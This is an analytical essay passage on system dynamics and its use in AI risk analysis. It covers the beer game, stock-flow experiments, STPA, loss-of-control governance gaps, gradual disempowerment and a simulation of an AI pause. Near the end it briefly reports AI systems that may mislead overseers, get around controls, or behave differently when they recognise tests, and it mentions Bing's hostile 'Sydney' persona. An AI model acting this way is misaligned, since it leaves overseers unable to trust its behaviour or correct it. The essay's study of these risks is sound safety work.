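People also need stronger evidence for a model when they want to act on it. In a RAND Corporation paper, *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Meadows had overstated how suitable their model was for making policy. Forrester had, for example, told a congressional committee that less investment in industry and food production would slow population growth. *American Scientist* contrasts World3, which about a dozen people built in a year or two, with climate models, which hundreds of scientists have checked against carefully collected measurements for decades. Climate modellers can also use well-understood physical laws, but nobody has comparable laws for birth rates or investment.

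### The beer game

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), John Sterman, who teaches system dynamics at MIT, used the beer game to test Forrester's claim that people misjudge the consequences of their own decision rules. Senge later made the exercise familiar to managers.

Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each week they fill the orders they receive and place orders with the next supplier up the chain. Orders and deliveries take several weeks to arrive, and the players can't talk to each other. Holding a case of beer costs $0.50 a week, while owing one to a customer costs $1. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from the fifth week on.

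That single step caused large swings in orders, which grew as they moved up the chain towards the brewery. The average team ran up costs of about $2,000, roughly ten times what a well-chosen ordering rule would have cost. Sterman found that players gave beer they had ordered but not yet received only about a third as much weight as beer in stock, so they kept reordering the same beer, much as the shop manager did with her goods.

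The game shows that intelligent people can turn steady demand into boom and bust, but its rules make this easy. Real firms can call their suppliers, look up outstanding orders and share sales figures, so the result is strongest as evidence about people who see only their own part of a system.

### When is the store fullest?

The beer game has delays, several stocks and four people who can confuse each other. Later experiments removed all of these. In Sweeney and Sterman's *Bathtub dynamics* (2000), graduate students saw graphs of water flowing into and out of a tub, and fewer than half could correctly sketch the amount in the tub.

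In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (2008, in print 2009), Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman gave an even simpler task to 173 students on a systems course at MIT. All had studied calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They saw a graph with one line for the number of people entering a department store each minute and another for the number leaving. Almost everyone could read it, with 96% finding the minute when most people entered and 95% the minute when most left. But only 44% could tell when the store was fullest, and only 31% when it was emptiest.

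Finding the fullest minute takes no arithmetic. More people enter than leave until minute 13, when the lines cross, so the store fills until then and empties afterwards. It must therefore be emptiest at the beginning or the end. The area between the lines is twice as large after minute 13 as before it, so more people leave than enter overall, and the store is emptiest at the end.

The most common mistake was to choose the minute when the store was filling or emptying fastest. Asked when the store was fullest, 29% chose minute 8, when entries exceeded exits by the most. Cronin and colleagues call such errors stock-flow failure and trace many of them to a habit of assuming that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows. Performance stayed poor when they used fewer data points, showed the data as bar charts or text, gave people more time, or offered small rewards.

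The mistake matters for climate policy. In the years before the study, people emitted greenhouse gases about twice as fast as natural processes removed them. The amount in the atmosphere would therefore keep rising, even as emissions fell, until emissions matched removals. Most adults in related experiments thought that stabilising emissions would be enough to stop the rise.

Still, someone who fails on the graph may manage a real store well, because she can see when it is full and close the doors. In *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*, Sterman suggests that people evolved to watch important stocks and correct them, for example by adding wood when a fire burns low. That works when the stock is visible and responds quickly. It works much less well for carbon dioxide or public debt, where people hear mostly about the flows.

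### Does a course help?

The same paper reports a test of Sterman's own half-term course at MIT. In the autumn of 2008, 255 students did the department store task on the first day, and their results were much like the earlier class's. In the ninth session, after two sessions and one assignment on stocks and flows, 167 of them did a different version, in which they saw one of eight patterns of flows and drew the number of people in the store.

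After the course, 25% of the students got the drawing wrong. Sterman compared them with 282 students who had done the same task on the first day of the course in 2007, when 46% got it wrong. On the hardest patterns, where the inflow followed a curve, the error rate was 41% after the course, compared with 64% in the first-day group. The share of all students who copied the shape of a flow was 13%, compared with 33% in the first-day group.

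This is a substantial improvement for so little teaching, but no control group took the same test at the same time without the course. Students in the two years had similar backgrounds, and those who left did so mostly because the course was full, so the comparison is reasonable. However, the 2008 students had seen a similar puzzle on the first day, which may have helped them later. They were also highly selected graduate students, and their teacher tested them about a week after the assignment was due. Although 86% of the students had played the beer game, most about a year earlier, it made no difference to their scores, so it seems to have taught them little about accumulation.

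Other studies that Sterman reviews have mixed results:

- A 90-minute "crash course" raised correct answers on a simple bathtub task from 36% to 54%. But only 64 of the 94 students took the second test, and the weaker ones may have been more likely to leave.
- Pala and Vennix did have a control group, and system dynamics students improved more on the department store task than students of research methods. But nobody had assigned the students to the courses at random, and they took the same test twice. On a manufacturing task, another group did worse after a full semester of system dynamics than before it.
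- Jensen's students had to keep populations of rabbits and foxes in balance, which is closer to making a real decision. Those who had studied system dynamics succeeded about as often as the others, but there were only 47 people in the three groups.

Together, these studies make it likely that a good course improves performance on problems like the ones it teaches. They give little reason to expect the same from a short workshop, which Sterman doubts would be enough. They also don't show that people who have taken a course run a company or a public service any better. Sterman proposed following students for years to see whether they recognise stocks and flows in everyday situations without being prompted. A direct test of managers would randomly assign some to the training and compare their later stock levels, hiring or costs with those of colleagues who had not taken it.

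## What does systems thinking add to the analysis of AI risk?

Much AI safety research tests the model itself. Researchers score its performance on questions or tasks, or act as attackers and try to make it misbehave (red-teaming). Systems thinking draws attention to the people and organisations around the model. Safety engineers have used it to look for gaps in how companies control AI. Others have used it to argue about how AI could change a whole society, or to simulate attempts to slow AI down.

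### Safety as a control problem

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, wanted accident investigators to go beyond assigning blame and include social and organisational causes. Older tools such as fault trees mostly trace an accident to parts that broke. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that these tools' assumptions about causes are no longer complete, partly because of computers.

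Leveson treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a government department, acts on a process and uses feedback to form a picture of how it is going. The slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* note that accidents often happen when this picture is wrong, as it was for the shop manager who ignored the goods on order. Control loops can also be stacked, as when a regulator controls a company that controls its engineers. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) models AI governance as a hierarchy of this kind.

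STPA turns the idea into a procedure, which *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides into four steps. In the first, analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, which system states could lead to them (the hazards), and where the system ends. In the other three, they draw the control loops, ask how each control action could be unsafe, and look for what might cause this.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe a case that shows what the last two steps involve. A machine learning model helped to decide which high-risk patients in the US would get extra care, and it used each patient's past healthcare costs as a measure of how ill they were. Here the loss might be serious illness that extra care could have prevented, and the hazard a very sick patient who isn't getting it. STPA looks for four kinds of unsafe action:

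| Kind of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller fails to take an action that safety requires | A very sick patient gets no extra care |
| The controller takes an action that creates a hazard | A healthier patient gets the last place |
| The action comes too early or too late | Care starts only after the illness has become severe |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | Care ends before the patient has recovered |

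A model that used healthcare costs as feedback underestimated the needs of Black patients in the US, who spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions. As a result, a very sick patient might get no extra care. No part of the system had malfunctioned, and the model might have predicted costs very accurately, so a test of those predictions would not have revealed the problem.

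The cause is easier to find in hindsight. The developers missed it even though they had worried about bias, and an STPA analyst who accepted costs as a measure of need would have missed it too.

STPA shares feedback loops with Forrester's system dynamics, but it doesn't need stocks, flows or a simulation. It is probably better described as a relative of system dynamics than as a descendant, because it comes more directly from engineering. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* updates the System Safety ideas of 1950s aerospace engineers, and Leveson and Stephanopoulos call their account of safety in processing plants "control-inspired". Forrester started out working on servomechanisms, so both traditions go back to control engineering. Leveson also draws on both in *Safety III* (2020), which includes causal loop diagrams alongside her control structures.

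### Reliable models and safe systems

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) used Leveson's ideas to criticise the first full International AI Safety Report, a research review written for governments by nearly a hundred experts. His main complaint was that the report confused the reliability of a model with the safety of the system around it. Accurate face recognition can do great harm if someone uses it to persecute a minority. Flying remains safe even though weather forecasts for aircraft are sometimes wrong, because pilots get new measurements and train for sudden changes.

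Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a part can be acceptable in one system and dangerous in another. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had worked well in a military tanker. But the version in the MAX differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and fatal accidents followed.

Dobbe also objected to the report's glossary, which defined a system as AI models plus parts such as interfaces and filters, leaving out the people who use them. He acknowledged that the report mentioned the need for system safety, though not in its executive summary.

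The next edition addresses some of these objections. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list system safety analysis among 14 ways to analyse and evaluate risk, with STPA as an example. They define safety as being unlikely to cause harm, whereas the 2025 glossary referred to avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe was one of the informal reviewers. But the definition of an AI system still leaves out people, and the discussion after the list of methods covers benchmarks and red-teaming, not system safety.

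The 2026 report also compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next slice may cover. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous cases will together miss only 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they miss the same cases. Kroll and colleagues criticise the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random. In a company that is always in a rush, for example, the same deadline could weaken both testing and review.

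Dobbe went further and called "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because nobody can judge a model's safety apart from its use. His argument shows that testing a model can't establish that everything people build with it is safe, but some of those systems may still be safe. His practical advice that a simpler model may be the better choice in many safety-critical settings is easier to accept.

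### Fifty gaps in the public record

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied systems thinking to a generic AI developer whose staff use AI to write code. They worried that people could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

For the governance part of their study, they used STECA, a method related to STPA for finding missing pieces in an early description of a system. No developer publishes such a description, so they assembled one from published safety frameworks, companies' reports on their models, and laws. They found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies.

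Four control actions had no named owner:

- Maintaining the policy on who and what has access.
- Assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter.
- Pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI's work.
- Reporting incidents.

The second is especially important because it corresponds to legal duties, so outsiders should be able to check who is responsible. Where the documents did name an enforcement mechanism, they often didn't say who wrote or updated the rules it enforced.

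The documents also named someone with the authority to widen the AI's deployment, but nobody with the authority to narrow it. If we think of the AI's permissions as a stock, the public record describes an inflow but no outflow. At a company with this arrangement, the AI's permissions could accumulate even if each new one seemed reasonable.

This finding covers only public documents, and developers may have assigned all these jobs internally without saying so. Because the team combined material from several sources, a gap in its generic developer may not exist at any particular company. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a company only needs to publish a name or has to create a new role.

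The methods also do not specify which losses matter. Carlucci and colleagues chose loss of control as a main concern, while Kroll and colleagues reject the focus on disasters from hypothetical future AI and prefer to study the systems people use now. STPA allows either choice because analysts pick the losses in the first step.

### Losing influence gradually

Some of the feedback loops that worry researchers run through the whole of society, beyond any boundary a company can draw around itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system seizes power.

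"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the idea that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers. In the US, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to spread ideas. If AI could fill most of these roles better or more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to look after people.

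One loop connects the economy to the state. Firms that replace workers with AI gain economic power (plus), which they can spend on lobbying (plus). More lobbying weakens the limits on replacing workers (minus), and weaker limits lead to more replacement (minus). The two minus signs cancel, so the loop is reinforcing.

Taxes could form another reinforcing loop. As AI produces more of a state's revenue, the state relies less on its citizens (minus) and so gives less weight to their interests (plus). It then does less to protect human work (plus), and AI takes over more of the economy (minus). Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that depend on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, and many countries that come to depend on AI revenue might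 also be democracies beforehand.

Culture also has feedback loops. People with AI companions have a reason to argue against the stigma of having one, and less stigma leads more people to get one. Another loop forms when AI-generated material ends up in the training data of later models. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot posted conversations in which it displayed a volatile and sometimes hostile personality called "Sydney". These posts became training data, and models from other companies could later fall into the same behaviour with a little prompting. The harm was small, but the case shows how a pattern can spread because machines reproduce it easily. Culture in turn affects politics, because people who get their news and advice from AI may also rely on it when they judge whether to limit AI.

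Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to keep another in check, as when governments regulate firms or voters replace governments, can shift the burden, much as in Senge's archetype. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, this replaces lost wages, but people then depend on the state, and the state depends on AI. Kulveit and colleagues still suggest taxing AI revenue, but expect measures like this to be mostly stopgaps.

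Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only reinforcing feedback and shows a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People who expect to lose their jobs or their vote may organise, and their opponents may organise in turn. Expectations alone can change events, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause the failure.

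"Only" is too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, elections and protests at some length and explain how AI could weaken each of them. But Jedlička is right that they say much more about how opposition might fade than about what might provoke it. He uses historical examples to illustrate possibilities, so they don't show that opposition would succeed. Opposition isn't necessarily reassuring either, since he thinks some of the most serious disruption could come from how people react to the prospect of advanced AI.

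The disagreement is partly about which feedback loops are stronger, and neither side has measured their strength. Kulveit and colleagues propose useful measures, such as AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. If these rose while people's political influence held steady, the links between the economy and the state would look weaker than Kulveit and colleagues fear.

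### Simulating a pause

Participants in AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, tried to model such a contest using system dynamics. In June 2026 they described a simulation of how governments might come to pause AI development. In the model, advances in AI make further advances easier, but they also cause harm. The harm angers the public, and this leads to regulation that slows the advances. Activists speed up this response and vested interests obstruct it. Safety research benefits from better AI, but also has to keep up with it.

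The team also built a much smaller model with a growing capacity and something that limits it. They report that the outcome depends on how quickly the gap between the two produces new limits, compared with how quickly it produces new capacity. The following equations are a reconstruction from that description and would need checking against the model's documentation. If C is capacity and L is the limiter,

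dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = b(C − L).

Subtracting the second from the first shows that the gap, C − L, grows at the rate a − b. It closes if b is larger than a. Starting from C = 1 and L = 0 with a = 0.3, capacity develops as follows:

| Time | Capacity, b = 0.5 | Capacity, b = 0.3 | Capacity, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 4 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 7 | 20.2 |
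| 30 | 2.5 | 10 | 58.3 |

Capacity levels off at 2.5 when b = 0.5, grows linearly when b = 0.3, and grows exponentially when b = 0.2. So regulation that keeps getting stricter may still fall further behind.

When b is larger than a, the final capacity is b/(b − a). This gives a little support to Meadows's view that weakening a reinforcing loop is better than strengthening a balancing one. Starting from the exponential case, lowering a by 0.15 limits capacity to 4, while raising b by the same amount limits it only to 7. But the model doesn't include how hard either change would be to make.

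The team emphasises that the path from an advance in AI to a new rule has many steps, each with its own delay. The equations above have no delay. If we add one by making the limiter respond to an earlier gap, capacity settles only when the delay is shorter than about 2.3 units of time, even with b = 0.5. With a longer delay, the limits overshoot and capacity swings more and more widely, like the shop's stock with k = 0.8. This supports the team's suggestion that transparency laws may matter more than they seem to, because they could help governments respond sooner.

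### False precision

The full model puts every variable on a scale from 0 to 1, where an AI capability of 1 means artificial general intelligence. Nobody knows what a value of 0.4 means for public anger. Critics of system dynamics have long objected that exact numbers make poorly understood ideas look settled, an objection also raised in the dispute over World3.

The team replies that it had the opposite experience. Assumptions that had seemed harmless became uncomfortable once they had to be exact enough to calculate with, and the team became aware of more things it didn't know. It regards the diagram of causes as the main product and uses the calculated results mostly to check for consistency.

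This is a convincing account of what the builders learned. But they designed the model's adjustable settings for activists and policymakers, who can move a slider and see a curve without having had those doubts. The builders also reconsidered their logic whenever the output seemed implausible. That is a reasonable way to find mistakes, but it means a plausible curve is not independent evidence for the model.

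They have not yet done a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the settings across reasonable ranges to see whether the results hold. They blame limited time and tools, and agree that results that depend on very precise settings would suggest an error. The small model shows why this matters. With a = 0.3, capacity levels off at 11 if b is 0.33 and at 31 if b is 0.31, and it never levels off if b is 0.29. Nobody can estimate the strength of political opposition that precisely. The model can still help people see that it matters whether a or b is larger, but it can't show which is larger in the real world.

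### Why researchers still need to test the model

System safety avoids false precision by using few numbers, but this has drawbacks. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts would draw different control structures from the same documents and find different hazards, though they argue that the methods at least make these judgements open to inspection. They also decline to estimate how likely or severe each hazard is, because that would require data on how often failures occur and models of their consequences, and neither is public for the most advanced AI. Outsiders can therefore list hazards but can't tell which is most urgent. Carlucci and colleagues leave that ranking to people who apply the methods inside a company and can see its incident and monitoring records.

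It is also unclear how much STPA adds to other ways of finding hazards in AI systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reports using STPA to find hazards in a very simple control system but does not compare the method with alternatives. In a fair comparison, several teams would analyze the same AI system with different methods, and researchers would count the real problems and false alarms each team reported.

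Some methods also assume that no part of the system deliberately works against the others. Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM, which studies how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. It assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't suit an AI system that deliberately tries to get around its controls. STPA doesn't depend on that assumption, and an analyst can include a loop in which an AI system misleads its overseers. But only evidence about a particular model can show whether it is inclined to do so, which is why Carlucci and colleagues want system safety methods to accompany tests of the model, not replace them. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently, which makes those tests harder to trust.
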